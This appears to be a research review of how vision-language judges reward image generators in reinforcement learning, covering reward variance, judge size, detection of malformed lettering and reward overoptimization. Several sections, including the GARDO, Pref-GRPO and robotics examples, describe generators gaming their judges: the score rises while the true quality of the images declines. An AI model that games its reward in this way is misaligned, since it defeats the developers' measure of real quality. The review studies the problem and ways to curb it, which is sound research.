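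Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a judge's rewards barely differ, even if the judge is perfectly accurate. They measure how much the rewards differ by reward variance, which is calculated over the outputs a generator is likely to produce for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random outputs.

Suppose four equally likely images, from worst to best, get rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 from one judge and 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 from another. The first judge ranks all six pairs correctly and the second gets one wrong, but the second judge's rewards have 575 times the variance. The V^(−1/3) bound on training time, where V is the variance of the rewards, is therefore about eight times larger with the more accurate judge.

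In an extreme case, a perfectly accurate reward model can provably make training arbitrarily slow, while another that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly makes it fast. The inaccurate model works because it gives one very good output a much higher reward than all the others, so its mistakes in ranking the rest hardly matter. The proof applies to a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for every possible output.

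They then tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own outputs and outputs from elsewhere, and added a sixth that ranked everything perfectly but gave nearly equal rewards. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Six models are a small sample, and the negative correlation is partly due to including the sixth model. Still, that model raised quality much more slowly than less accurate ones.

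The choice of outputs used to measure accuracy also mattered. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on outputs from other sources was the most accurate on such outputs, at 76.2%, but the least accurate on the language model's own, at 58.7%. It also had the lowest reward variance. An image judge could likewise score well on a public benchmark but be of little use for training a particular generator.

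High reward variance doesn't guarantee a good judge, because random rewards vary too. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's score the most, but the reward model was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise to match. Which reward model worked best also depended on the language model being trained. This suggests that the ranking of image judges also depends on which generator they train.

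Choosing among finished images is different because only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice. With Seedream, the two smallest judges helped slightly more in search than in RL, whereas the three larger ones helped more in RL. This pattern would fit the small judges giving rewards too close together to train on, which would hurt search less. But the small judges' advantage in search was only 0.2 and 1.0 points, and search used a different version of each judge.

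*RewardDance* tracked reward variance over windows of 1,000 training steps. With the 1B and 2B judges, the variance shrank early and almost vanished, while with the 26B judge it stayed high until late in training. The paper takes sustained variance as a sign that the generator is still exploring and hasn't found a way to exploit the judge. *UniWorld-V2* (2025) found a similar variance pattern in image editing with untrained VLMs of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest judge again produced the best editor.

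Reward variance can fall because the generator's images become alike, or because the judge stops distinguishing images that still differ. With a fixed reference image, for example, a small judge might soon answer "yes" with near certainty to every new image. The curves don't show which of these happened. A window of 1,000 steps also covers many prompts, so variance can stay high because some prompts are easier than others, even if the judge gives nearly equal rewards to all images for the same prompt. Razin and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring variance within each prompt.

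*UniWorld-V2* partly remedies the illusory advantage that arises when a group's rewards are almost equal. When an editor is asked to turn a car red, nearly all its attempts may succeed, and the judge may rate them all above 0.95. The method discards such groups, which have a high average reward and low variance, so that the editor doesn't learn from noise. But if the judge rates the images highly because it can't detect their remaining faults, discarding the group leaves those faults uncorrected.

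### Judges that differ in more than size

*Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares four VLMs as judges in its training method, CompGen. CompGen generates training prompts of increasing difficulty from diagrams of objects, attributes and relations. The judge answers yes-or-no questions about each part of the picture, and the reward is the average probability of "yes". The generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly weak model.

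| Judge | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIFA | T2I-CompBench | DSG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 62.2% | 78.7% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 42.0% | 64.0% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 64.6% | 57.2% |
| CLIP-FlanT5-XXL | 45.1% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 31.6% | 73.7% | 60.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.2% | 74.5% | 84.8% | 37.4% | 76.0% | 64.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 53.9% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 37.7% | 77.2% | 66.6% |

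The evidence that the weakest judge, InstructBLIP, improved the generator depends heavily on one benchmark. The average gain across all five benchmarks was 2.3 points, but most of that came from T2I-CompBench, where InstructBLIP produced the best generator of any judge. Across the other four, the average gain was only 0.6 points, with no change on GenEval and a loss of 2.4 points on TIFA. The T2I-CompBench result may be unusually high because the benchmark's automatic scoring makes some of the same mistakes as InstructBLIP.

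The two LLaVA judges have the same number of parameters, but training with the newer one produced a generator that scored 2.2 points higher on average. How the judge was questioned also mattered. With VQAScore, a reward that asks a single question about the whole prompt, LLaVA-1.6-13B raised the average to only 61.4%, less than the older LLaVA achieved with CompGen's separate questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable judges produce better generators, but their results table doesn't separately measure how well the four judges assess images, and ranking the judges by the generators they produced would assume the conclusion.

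In *Read It Back*, a newer study, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and BAGEL, and compared nine judges from four families, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters. Their reward, like PromptEcho's, measures the probability a VLM assigns to the prompt given the image. The best separate judge for BAGEL was a 30B version of Qwen3-VL, not the 235B one. Liu and colleagues had found that PromptEcho worked better with a 32B judge than with an 8B one, so results may improve with judge size only up to a point.

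BAGEL, a unified model, did better still when it was its own judge. The part that interprets images supplied the rewards for the part that makes them. It gained 5.5 points on GenEval, compared with 4.3 with the best separate judge, and was also about 2 points ahead on GenEval 2 and on WISE, a test of world knowledge. BAGEL is not exceptionally good at interpreting images, and its counting score in GapEval was low. Huang and colleagues suggest that its judgments suit its own pictures because both parts share a vision encoder and pretraining data.

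This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the generator, though it doesn't show that shared components are the cause. The 235B judge's result may arise because a better language model can predict more of a prompt from its earlier words, which could make its probabilities depend less on the picture. The rewards for different pictures would then be closer together, even if the model's vision were as good or better.

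Larger judges don't reliably choose better images either. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, VLMs tried to pick the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. According to human labels, an 8B judge chose correctly for 71.1% of the prompts and a 38B judge for 75.4%. But when two automatic graders assessed every possible set of 16 images, the 38B judge scored less than one point higher than the 8B judge, and a 14B judge scored higher than both. Part of the 38B judge's advantage in the human labels may therefore be luck.

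The generator also limits what selection can achieve. For prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, the 38B judge's choices were still 34 points behind single images from a version of the generator trained by RL. When people looked through images from the generator without RL, they found a correct one among the first eight for only 52% of these prompts. For the rest, no judge could have selected a correct image from those eight. RL can overcome this limit by making rare successes more common.

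The detector that supplied the RL rewards was worse at selection than the 8B VLM. On prompts about objects the detector could recognize, the two automatic graders scored its pick from 16 images as correct for 43.2% of prompts, compared with 46.0% for the VLM's pick. They scored a single image from the generator trained with that detector as correct for 54.6%. So a judge can be more useful for training a generator than its selection results suggest.

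### What a size comparison can't separate

Most of these experiments vary parameter count, which is only a rough stand-in for visual skill because it includes both the part of a VLM that processes the image and the part that handles language. In *RewardDance*, accuracy on new pairs hardly changed from the 4B to the 8B judge, then rose by nine points with the 26B judge. That gain could come from better vision, better use of what the judge sees, or both, and the total parameter count isn't enough to tell which.

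Across model families, a judge's size is only loosely connected to how well it judges. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) found that larger judges generally did better within a family, but also that Qwen3.5 9B beat Gemma 3 27B and roughly matched Qwen3-VL 32B. *EditReward* (2025) trained two 7B VLMs in the same way, and the newer one was more accurate on three of four benchmarks. Luo and colleagues also found that special training can make up for a tenfold difference in size.

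How a judge checks its own answer can matter as much as its strength. *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* (2026) adds a step that removes any claim in the judge's assessment that the picture doesn't support. Stronger judges still led to better edits, but small judges with this check gave more reliable rewards than larger ones without it.

The judges in *RewardDance* had also learned from human preferences. A larger judge may have learned more from the same human labels, so the experiment shows that a generator benefits when its judge predicts people's choices better, but not what would happen if no one could label the remaining faults. The other experiments described here with untrained VLMs avoid this problem, but automatic graders, not people, scored most of their results.

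The theory of reward variance concerns how fast a generator improves, so a generator that looks worse with one judge after a fixed number of training steps may only need more steps. In *RewardDance*, however, the rewards from the small judges lost variance early, which suggests that more steps would have added little.

The largest gap is that few of these studies establish that the judge was weaker than the generator at the skill being tested. CompGen's generator probably made many mistakes that all four judges could see, so its results compare better and worse judges of a weak generator. *RewardDance* comes closer to testing a weaker judge, because Seedream is a strong generator and the smallest judge barely improved it. But the judges' accuracy figures cover overall preferences, while the improvement from training varied greatly between skills. Seedream's GenEval score rose from 0.67 to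 0.88 for counting but only from 0.43 to 0.52 for position.

Researchers could test this by choosing one fault in Seedream's pictures, such as a wrong count, and measuring t and f on it for each of the five judges. They would then train a copy of Seedream with each judge. If the fault persisted only under judges with t close to f, the cause would be those judges' inability to see it, regardless of their size.

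## Whether judges can see the errors that remain in rendered text

Lettering is a good skill for studying one kind of fault at a time, because the prompt states exactly which characters the picture should contain. A sign can have the wrong letters, or it can have the right letters badly drawn, with a stroke missing, added or bent. Judges detect these two faults very unevenly. Generators now produce wrong letters much less often than they used to, but several groups argue that ordinary judges can hardly see when the right letters are badly drawn.

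### Scoring a sign by its transcription

The usual reward for lettering comes from a text reader, a program that transcribes the writing in an image. (The technical name is optical character recognition, or OCR.) A VLM can do the same job. A formula then compares the transcript with the intended text:

S = 1 − N_e / N_t

N_t is the number of characters in the intended text. N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

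If the prompt asks for COFFEE and the sign says COFFE, one letter is missing, so the reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. If all six letters are present but the second F lacks its middle bar, the reader may still transcribe the sign as COFFEE. The edit distance is then zero and the reward is 1, the same as for a flawless sign. In a group of two flawless signs, one sign with the broken F and one sign that says COFFE, the mean reward is then 0.96. The sign with the broken F gets the same positive advantage as the flawless signs, and training makes all three more likely.

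The difficulty grows as spelling improves. If a generator misspells a sign in 20% of its images, nearly every group of 16 contains a misspelling. At 2%, about 72% of groups contain none. If the reader transcribes every image in such a group correctly, all of them get a reward of 1 and the generator learns nothing, even if many letters are malformed. Rewards in these groups differ only when the reader makes a mistake, such as misreading an ornate but well-formed letter.

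Transcription rewards still work well for spelling. In *VAR RL Done Right*, Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained NextFlow, a 7-billion-parameter generator, with a more elaborate transcription reward. For each intended word, the reward adds points for an exact match and for how close the nearest match is, and it subtracts points for extra or missing characters. Training raised the share of correct words from 55.4% to 78.4% on CVTG-2K, a benchmark whose prompts each call for several pieces of text.

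Sun and colleagues also multiply both marks by the reader's confidence in its transcript, which could lower the reward for some broken letters. If the reader transcribes COFFEE correctly from two signs, with a confidence of 0.98 for a flawless sign and 0.80 for one with a broken F, the rewards are 1.96 and 1.60 instead of being equal. The paper shows examples of letters that training repaired, but it measures only whether the text was right, not how many broken letters disappeared or whether the confidence scores contributed to the repairs.

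### Why readers pass over broken letters

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, describe two reasons why OCR models and VLMs judge letter shapes poorly. The first is correction. Developers train OCR models to recover text from blurred or partly hidden writing, so a good model fills in a missing stroke from the rest of the word. This helps when reading a crumpled receipt, but it hides the fault from a generator's reward. The second is omission, in which the model skips writing that is too distorted for it to transcribe.

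Zhu and colleagues argue that both habits, correction and omission, inflate the reward. Correction clearly does, but omission can raise or lower it. If the reader skips a garbled COFFEE that the prompt asked for, six characters are missing from the transcript and the reward falls to zero. Omission inflates the reward only when the prompt did not ask for the garbled text, such as scribble on a menu in the background. A plain transcription reward therefore penalises badly malformed text that the prompt requested, even though the reader does not identify letters as malformed.

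To measure how well models detect such faults, the researchers asked them to transcribe the text in generated images and replace each malformed character with a marker. A model's answer counted as right if its number of markers was between 0.7 and about 1.4 times the true number. The table gives each model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of faults it detects. It also shows how much of the text each model read correctly. The last row is TextPecker, a specialised judge the researchers made by further training Qwen3-VL-8B.

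| Model | Malformed characters, English (F1) | Malformed characters, Chinese (F1) | Text read, English | Text read, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5, a text reader | 0.00 | 0.02 | 72.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41.5% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 55.6% | 75.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 75.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| TextPecker | 0.86 | 0.93 | 91.8% | 97.2% |

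Before the extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B read the text better than any other model in the comparison but detected almost none of the malformed characters. So a developer who picks a judge for its reading ability may get one that misses nearly all of these errors.

The text reader's scores are low partly because such programs aren't built to follow an instruction about markers. The VLMs were given the instruction, but in only one wording. Telling the models which part of the image to read helped a little in English, raising GPT-5 from 0.17 to 0.27 and InternVL3-8B from 0.18 to 0.29, but it didn't help GPT-5 in Chinese. The test also counts markers without checking that they are on the right characters, so even the low scores may include some answers that marked the wrong ones.

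### Asking an untrained VLM about each fault

*TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept an ordinary VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, as the judge and asked it more specific questions. It ran the model on each image three times to get eight yes-or-no answers in total. Two are about the whole image, namely whether readable text is missing altogether and whether any character is severely misshapen. Three are about missing, added or replaced words, and three are about the same errors in characters. The reward is the share of the eight answers that indicate no fault.

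A sign that says COFFE should therefore score 7/8, and so should one with a badly broken F, if the VLM notices it. Only one of the eight questions is about the shape of letters, and the answers don't record how many faults there are, so a poster with one misshapen character gets the same score as a poster with thirty.

They trained three generators with this reward, then had a separate reader, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, transcribe the text in the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the transcript and the intended text rose from 0.588 to 0.603 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from 0.577 to 0.608 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.874 to 0.889 for Z-Image-Turbo. The share of Z-Image-Turbo images with every word right rose from 52.8% to 56.5%. The published percentages fit a test of 540 images, so this would be a gain of 20 images, which could be due to chance. Still, all three generators improved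 with both DPO and RL, and people who compared the images preferred the text from the RL-trained generators to the text from the originals.

These checks are independent of the training judge, Qwen3.5-9B, which read the images for the paper's results on LongText-Bench, a test of longer passages. But PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, like other text-reading models, tends to read malformed letters as correct ones, and the human vote didn't count malformed letters. The paper therefore shows that an untrained VLM can improve a generator's spelling, but not whether it improved the letter shapes. Removing the two image-level questions lowered FLUX.1-dev's similarity score from 0.608 to 0.584, but one of those questions asks whether there is any text at all, so the drop can't be attributed to the question about shapes.

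Cui and colleagues state that performance stayed consistent when they replaced Qwen3.5-9B with VLMs from the Qwen3-VL family, though the main paper gives no figures. If one of the replacements was as insensitive to malformed characters as Qwen3-VL-8B was in the marker test, the gains probably came mostly from the questions about spelling rather than the one about shapes. But a yes-or-no question about severe distortion may be easier than marking every malformed character, so a model that did poorly on the marker test might still have answered the shape question well.

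### Teaching a judge to see malformed characters

To build TextPecker, Zhu and colleagues instead trained the VLM on examples of malformed text. They first had several generators, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, make text-heavy pictures. A text-recognition tool produced a rough transcript of each picture, which annotators corrected, marking the malformed characters. They used a separate marker for words whose letters had run together too badly to count.

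Human labelling couldn't cover Chinese, which has more than 8,000 characters that can each go wrong in many ways. So the researchers also wrote a program that stores each character as a sequence of strokes. It deletes strokes, swaps their positions or inserts strokes from other characters, then prints the results on varied backgrounds alongside normal characters. The full dataset has 1.4 million examples, about half of them labelled by people.

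With the human labels alone, the version built on Qwen3-VL-8B reached an F1 score of 0.76 for malformed Chinese characters, and the share of Chinese text it read correctly fell from 94.7% to 83.9%. Adding the artificial faults raised the F1 score to 0.93 and the share of text read correctly to 97.2%.

TextPecker learned what malformed characters look like from people and from a program that created the faults, not from a stronger model, as EditScore did. It is less clear what the training changed inside the VLM. Qwen3-VL-8B may already have detected the broken strokes without using that information in its judgments, or it may have learned to detect them. Either way, its failure before training wasn't due to a fixed limit on VLMs of its size.

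The judge does less well on pictures from an unfamiliar generator. Zhu and colleagues tested another version of TextPecker, built on InternVL3-8B, on pictures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which had supplied none of the training images. Its F1 score was 0.75 on ordinary lettering and 0.57 on extremely stylised lettering, compared with 0.00 and 0.09 for InternVL3-8B without TextPecker's training. Decorative lettering often joins or bends strokes deliberately, so even people may disagree about which letters are malformed.

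The reward has two parts. The first, S_E, pairs each intended word with the most similar word in the transcript and measures how closely they match, with a penalty for words left over on either side. The second concerns the shapes:

S_Q = 1 − 5 · N_a / N_P, or 0 if that is negative

N_a is the number of malformed characters, and N_P is the number of characters in the picture. The factor of 5 makes rare faults count for more. The total reward is the average of S_E and S_Q.

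For COFFEE with one broken F, S_Q is 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. The marker also counts as a wrong character in the transcript, which lowers S_E to 0.83, so the total is 0.50 instead of the 1 that a plain transcription reward would give. A sign that reads COFFE in perfect letters gets 0.83 for S_E and 1 for S_Q, for a total of 0.92. On a short word, the generator therefore gets a higher reward for leaving a letter out than for drawing it badly. The imbalance shrinks with longer texts, since one malformed character in 60 lowers S_Q only to 0.92.

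Tencent's WeChat Vision team reached a similar conclusion in *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on an image generator for a consumer app. The team found open VLMs weak at detecting malformed characters, particularly Chinese ones, and trained a separate model to detect missing or extra strokes, blur and misalignment. Their reward also covers text that the prompt didn't request. Where such text would be plausible, the reward penalizes pseudo-characters but not legible writing. Where text would be out of place, any visible writing lowers the reward. A plain transcription reward doesn't fit these cases because there is no intended text to compare with.

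Another judge in *WeLM-Image* scores visual naturalness. It checks for signs that an image is synthetic, such as plastic-looking skin, tiny repeated patterns, local details that make no sense and lighting that is too even. Like broken strokes, these faults are small and easy to overlook, but the judge has no intended text to check them against.

The team also trained a detector for malformed structures in general. They found that an ordinary VLM was poor at spotting a deformity unaided, but could locate and explain it confidently once told roughly what kind of deformity the image contained. They used these explanations as training data, so they needed only a modest number of human labels. This suggests that VLMs detect more about such faults than they report unprompted. However, a VLM told to expect a deformed hand may also confidently describe one when the hand is normal.

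WeLM-Image's test results are little evidence of whether these judges helped. On the WeGenBench benchmark, the model rendered 64% of sentences correctly, compared with 56% for the next-best open model in the comparison. But its text quality score of 0.84 was lower than those of nine of the 14 other open entries. The report has no run without the specialised judge for characters, and differences in data and architecture could explain either result.

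### Training with a plain reader and with a specialised judge

In the TextPecker paper, Zhu and colleagues compared two rewards directly by training each generator once with a plain transcription reward from PP-OCRv5 and once with the TextPecker reward. They then used TextPecker to check four images for each of 314 English and 417 Chinese prompts. The table shows the average share of characters it marked as malformed.

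| Generator and language | Before RL | Plain transcription reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 32.9% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 32.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-Image, English | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.7% |

In English, most of the improvement came with the plain reward, which was supplied by a reader that had scored zero at marking malformed characters. This part of the table is also better supported, because TextPecker was not used to train the generators in the middle column, so its scores for them are independent. In the last column, TextPecker supplied both the reward and the final score, so a malformed character it missed in training would also go uncounted in the test.

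Many of the English errors were probably visible to the reader, so the large English improvement doesn't refute the claim that training can't remove an invisible error. The plain reward misses a malformed letter only if the reader transcribes it correctly. If the reader transcribes a broken F as a P, or skips the word, the reward falls as it would for a misspelling.

On the strict view, training leaves the ratio of invisible faults to correct characters unchanged, which puts a rough limit on how many faults could have been invisible to the reader. After training, 2.4% of FLUX.1-dev's characters were malformed and 97.6% were well formed. Even if all the remaining faults were invisible, the same ratio before training, when 67.2% of characters were well formed, gives only 1.7 invisible faults per hundred characters, or about 5% of the 32.8 that were malformed. So either the reader had reacted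 in some way to at least 95% of the malformed characters, or the improvement carried over to some that it couldn't detect. The generator could also have learned to draw larger letters or less surplus text, which would lower the share of malformed characters without any improvement in how it forms difficult ones.

The Chinese results fit the strict view much better. By the same calculation, the plain reader may have been unable to detect up to 4.6 of Qwen-Image's 6.7 malformed characters per hundred, or about two-thirds. The plain reward removed less than a third of the malformed characters, and the specialised judge lowered their share by a further two percentage points. This is also the closest of the four cases to the situation in dispute, because the generator already wrote Chinese well and a reader could recognise many of its imperfect characters from the correct strokes.

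A second set of runs, with two added rewards for general attractiveness, gave a similar pattern. The version of TextPecker built on InternVL3-8B supplied the specialised reward and scored the results. The share of malformed Chinese characters fell from 7.8% before training to 5.6% with the plain reward and 3.0% with the specialised one. For FLUX.1-dev in English, the figures were 33.6%, 1.8% and 0.9%, in the same order.

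The two rewards in the first table differ in both formula and reader, but a further comparison separates the effects of these changes. When Zhu and colleagues used the word-matching formula for FLUX.1-dev but kept PP-OCRv5 as the reader, the share of malformed characters stayed at 2.4%. Replacing the reader with TextPecker lowered it to 1.6%, and adding S_Q lowered it to 1.2%. The improvement over the plain reward therefore came from detecting malformed characters, not from the word-matching formula.

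However, differences of a percentage point or two need caution, because two of the paper's tables disagree by more than that for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One implies that the plain reward left 6.0% of characters malformed, and the other implies 9.3%. The second table lists the other version of TextPecker as the scorer, which might explain the difference, but the two tables give the same scores to three decimal places for the generator before training and after training with the full reward.

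Zhu and colleagues also report spelling scores from three benchmarks that use ordinary text-reading models. These scores are a more independent check on the last column, though they measure a different skill. TextPecker beat the plain reward in nine of 11 comparisons. For FLUX.1-dev on OneIG-Bench, one of the three, the text score was 0.57 before training, 0.75 with the plain reward and 0.85 with TextPecker. The specialised judge transcribes generated text more accurately than PP-OCRv5, so it should also give a better reward for spelling. That would explain these gains even if training had repaired no broken strokes.

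The evaluators' scores sometimes conflict. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CVTG-2K, switching from the plain reward to TextPecker raised the benchmark's own text score from 0.51 to 0.60 but lowered TextPecker's spelling score from 0.67 to 0.59. Zhu and colleagues attribute such conflicts to ordinary readers scoring malformed text too highly. But TextPecker measured nearly the same share of malformed characters in both sets of images, 5.7% and 5.6%, so that explanation doesn't fit this case well.

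On this evidence, generators can learn to produce far fewer malformed letters under a judge that never identifies one, provided that enough of those letters disrupt the judge's transcript. The remaining errors are increasingly ones that a reader silently corrects, and specialised training lets a judge penalise these too. The estimate of how much that helps relies on TextPecker's scores for generators that were trained with TextPecker as the judge. People who read Chinese could check it by counting the malformed characters in images from the two trained versions of Qwen-Image, without knowing which version made each image.

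## Whether the gains survive longer training

A judge that can't recognise a badly drawn letter can still improve a generator's lettering, because many bad letters also cause errors in the transcript. But longer training with the same judge can make the generator worse, because training favours changes that raise the score even when they also introduce faults the judge can't see. In the filtering model, the ratio of images with an invisible error to correct images stays the same only if the error occurs independently of everything the judge rewards.

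### A visible gain with an invisible cost

Suppose a generator draws a shop front and the judge scores only the sign's legibility. Each time the generator makes the letters bolder, the sign becomes more legible, though by less than the last time, and the growing letters distort the door and windows further.

| Steps bolder | Legibility added | Damage added | Judge's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
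| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 6.75 | −3.25 |

The picture is best after two steps and worse than at the start after five, but the judge's score rises at every step. The judge gives two equally bold signs the same score whether the windows are bent or straight. A judge whose scores reflected even a quarter of the damage would stop the generator after three steps.

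In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps with character-recognition software as the judge. The lettering score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.52. The score from HPSv3, a human-preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. When an object detector supplied the reward instead, GenEval rose to 0.95 and HPSv3 fell to 6.73. The generator had learned to make noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

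Such losses aren't inevitable, since the version of this generator that Lee and colleagues measured had gained as much in lettering without losing anything on GenEval. But a real decline is likely in the lettering run, because three other preference and aesthetic scores fell along with HPSv3. HPSv3 alone would be weaker evidence, because it can miss errors. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained on HPSv3 that added a person to a picture of a chef's hat behind a snowball and still got a high score.

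### The curve measured in text

The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of texts with this model and trained smaller judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each judge and tracked the gold score of its outputs.

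They measured how far optimisation had gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of the starting model. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality under best-of-N selection is

d(a − bd)

The constant a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b how strongly further optimisation reduces it. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. Halving b doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. These values only illustrate the shape, because selection in practice rarely reaches such a large d. Best-of-16 has a d of about 1.4, and even best-of-60,000, the most Gao and colleagues tried, reaches only 3.2. They had chosen the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

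For RL the formula is d(a − b log d), which peaks at a distance of d = e^(a/b − 1), where its height is b times d. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits direct training on preference pairs, which uses no separate reward model.

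Larger judges had a smaller b. In RL, a was nearly the same for judges of every size, so a larger judge helped almost entirely by letting true quality rise for longer. More training data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance at any size.

The size of the generator mattered much less. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from a given judge than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level. But true quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, so the bigger generator didn't exploit a fixed judge any sooner. This comparison covers only two generators, and the study used only text and measured true quality with another model's score instead of human opinion.

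### Where the curves part for images

Image studies find the same general pattern but locate the turning point less precisely. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev on a judge built from about 5 million human votes. The judge's score kept rising, while actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore, an older preference model. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), PickScore was the independent measure, and it rose with the judge's score early in training, then stalled or declined.

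*Pref-GRPO* reports that with HPSv2, an earlier version of HPSv3, as the judge, images began to collapse into garish colours at around step 160, while the reward continued to rise. With another judge, UnifiedReward, the images also deteriorated, but later.

UnifiedReward may have lasted longer because it is better at detecting visual flaws. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one containing a malformed object. Counting ties as half, UnifiedReward preferred the clean image in 65% of pairs and HPS in 53%, which is close to chance. But the two judges differ in many ways, and *Pref-GRPO* attributes the earlier collapse under HPSv2 to the narrower spread of its scores within a group. RewardDance's small judges also lost reward variance earlier than its largest one, though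 variance is only indirect evidence about quality. None of these image studies tracks human ratings throughout training for judges that differ only in skill, so a stronger judge plausibly delays the decline for images, but this is unproven.

The evidence is better for cases where the judge stays the same and the generator is more capable. Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of the Janus-Pro generator with the same judges. GPT-4o then rated the realism of the images from 0 to 1.

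| Judge supplying the reward | Janus-Pro 1B | Janus-Pro 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| ORM, a VLM trained to check images against prompts | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 |

HPS made the small model's images more realistic and the large model's less so, and the two ended at nearly the same level. Agreement with the prompt also rose for the small model, from 0.24 to 0.30, and fell for the large one, from 0.43 to 0.42. Aesthetic scores, which are closest to what HPS measures, rose for both. This is what we would expect if HPS could correct the small model's coarse mistakes but could do little for the large one beyond making its colours brighter. However, the large model still improved with another judge, ORM.

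Ban and colleagues found a similar result. They trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 on human-preference judges alone, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the trained versions with the originals. Ideogram 4 was the better generator before training, rated 1204 to FLUX.2-dev's 1133 in blind human votes, though it has less than a third as many parameters. With the judge built from 5 million votes, the trained FLUX.2-dev won 51% of comparisons with its original, and the trained Ideogram 4 won only 27%. With PickScore as the judge, the figures were 46% and 33%. Ideogram 4 also did worse with both judges when GPT-5.4 was the evaluator. These figures are for the best of five versions saved during each run, so no saved version of Ideogram 4 had improved.

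The two generators had different training settings, and Ideogram 4 also had an extra reward for lettering, which training had damaged. The comparison therefore can't isolate skill as the cause. It fits with the Janus-Pro results, and both differ from what Gao and colleagues found with language models, where the larger generator still gained, but less. One possible reason is that their judges were trained on labels for the language model's own outputs, and so could still detect some of its mistakes.

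The clearest example of a VLM's rewards diverging from actual success comes from robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using a VLM to judge from video whether it had succeeded. The VLM's reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often reported success when the robot had only done the much easier step of picking the object up. The researchers then used a few demonstrations to search for a better instruction for the VLM, giving false passes a hundred times the weight of missed successes. Robots trained with the improved instructions learned better, so some of these failures came from the original instructions.

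### Stopping early and staying close to the start

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. The judge's own score keeps rising even then, so finding the stopping point requires an independent check. That check can be slow and expensive because it doesn't have to cover every training image. In a full run by Ban and colleagues, the judge scored about 173,000 images. Comparing five saved versions of the generator with the original on 1,000 prompts takes 5,000 comparisons, which people could do.

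Stopping early limits the damage, but as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out, it doesn't remove the cause. It also prevents any further progress on faults the judge can detect. If a generator is already too good for its judge, as Ideogram 4 may have been, it is better not to train it with that judge at all.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model works more gradually. If β is the strength of the penalty, training that runs to its optimum makes an image's final probability proportional to

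(starting probability) × e^(reward/β)

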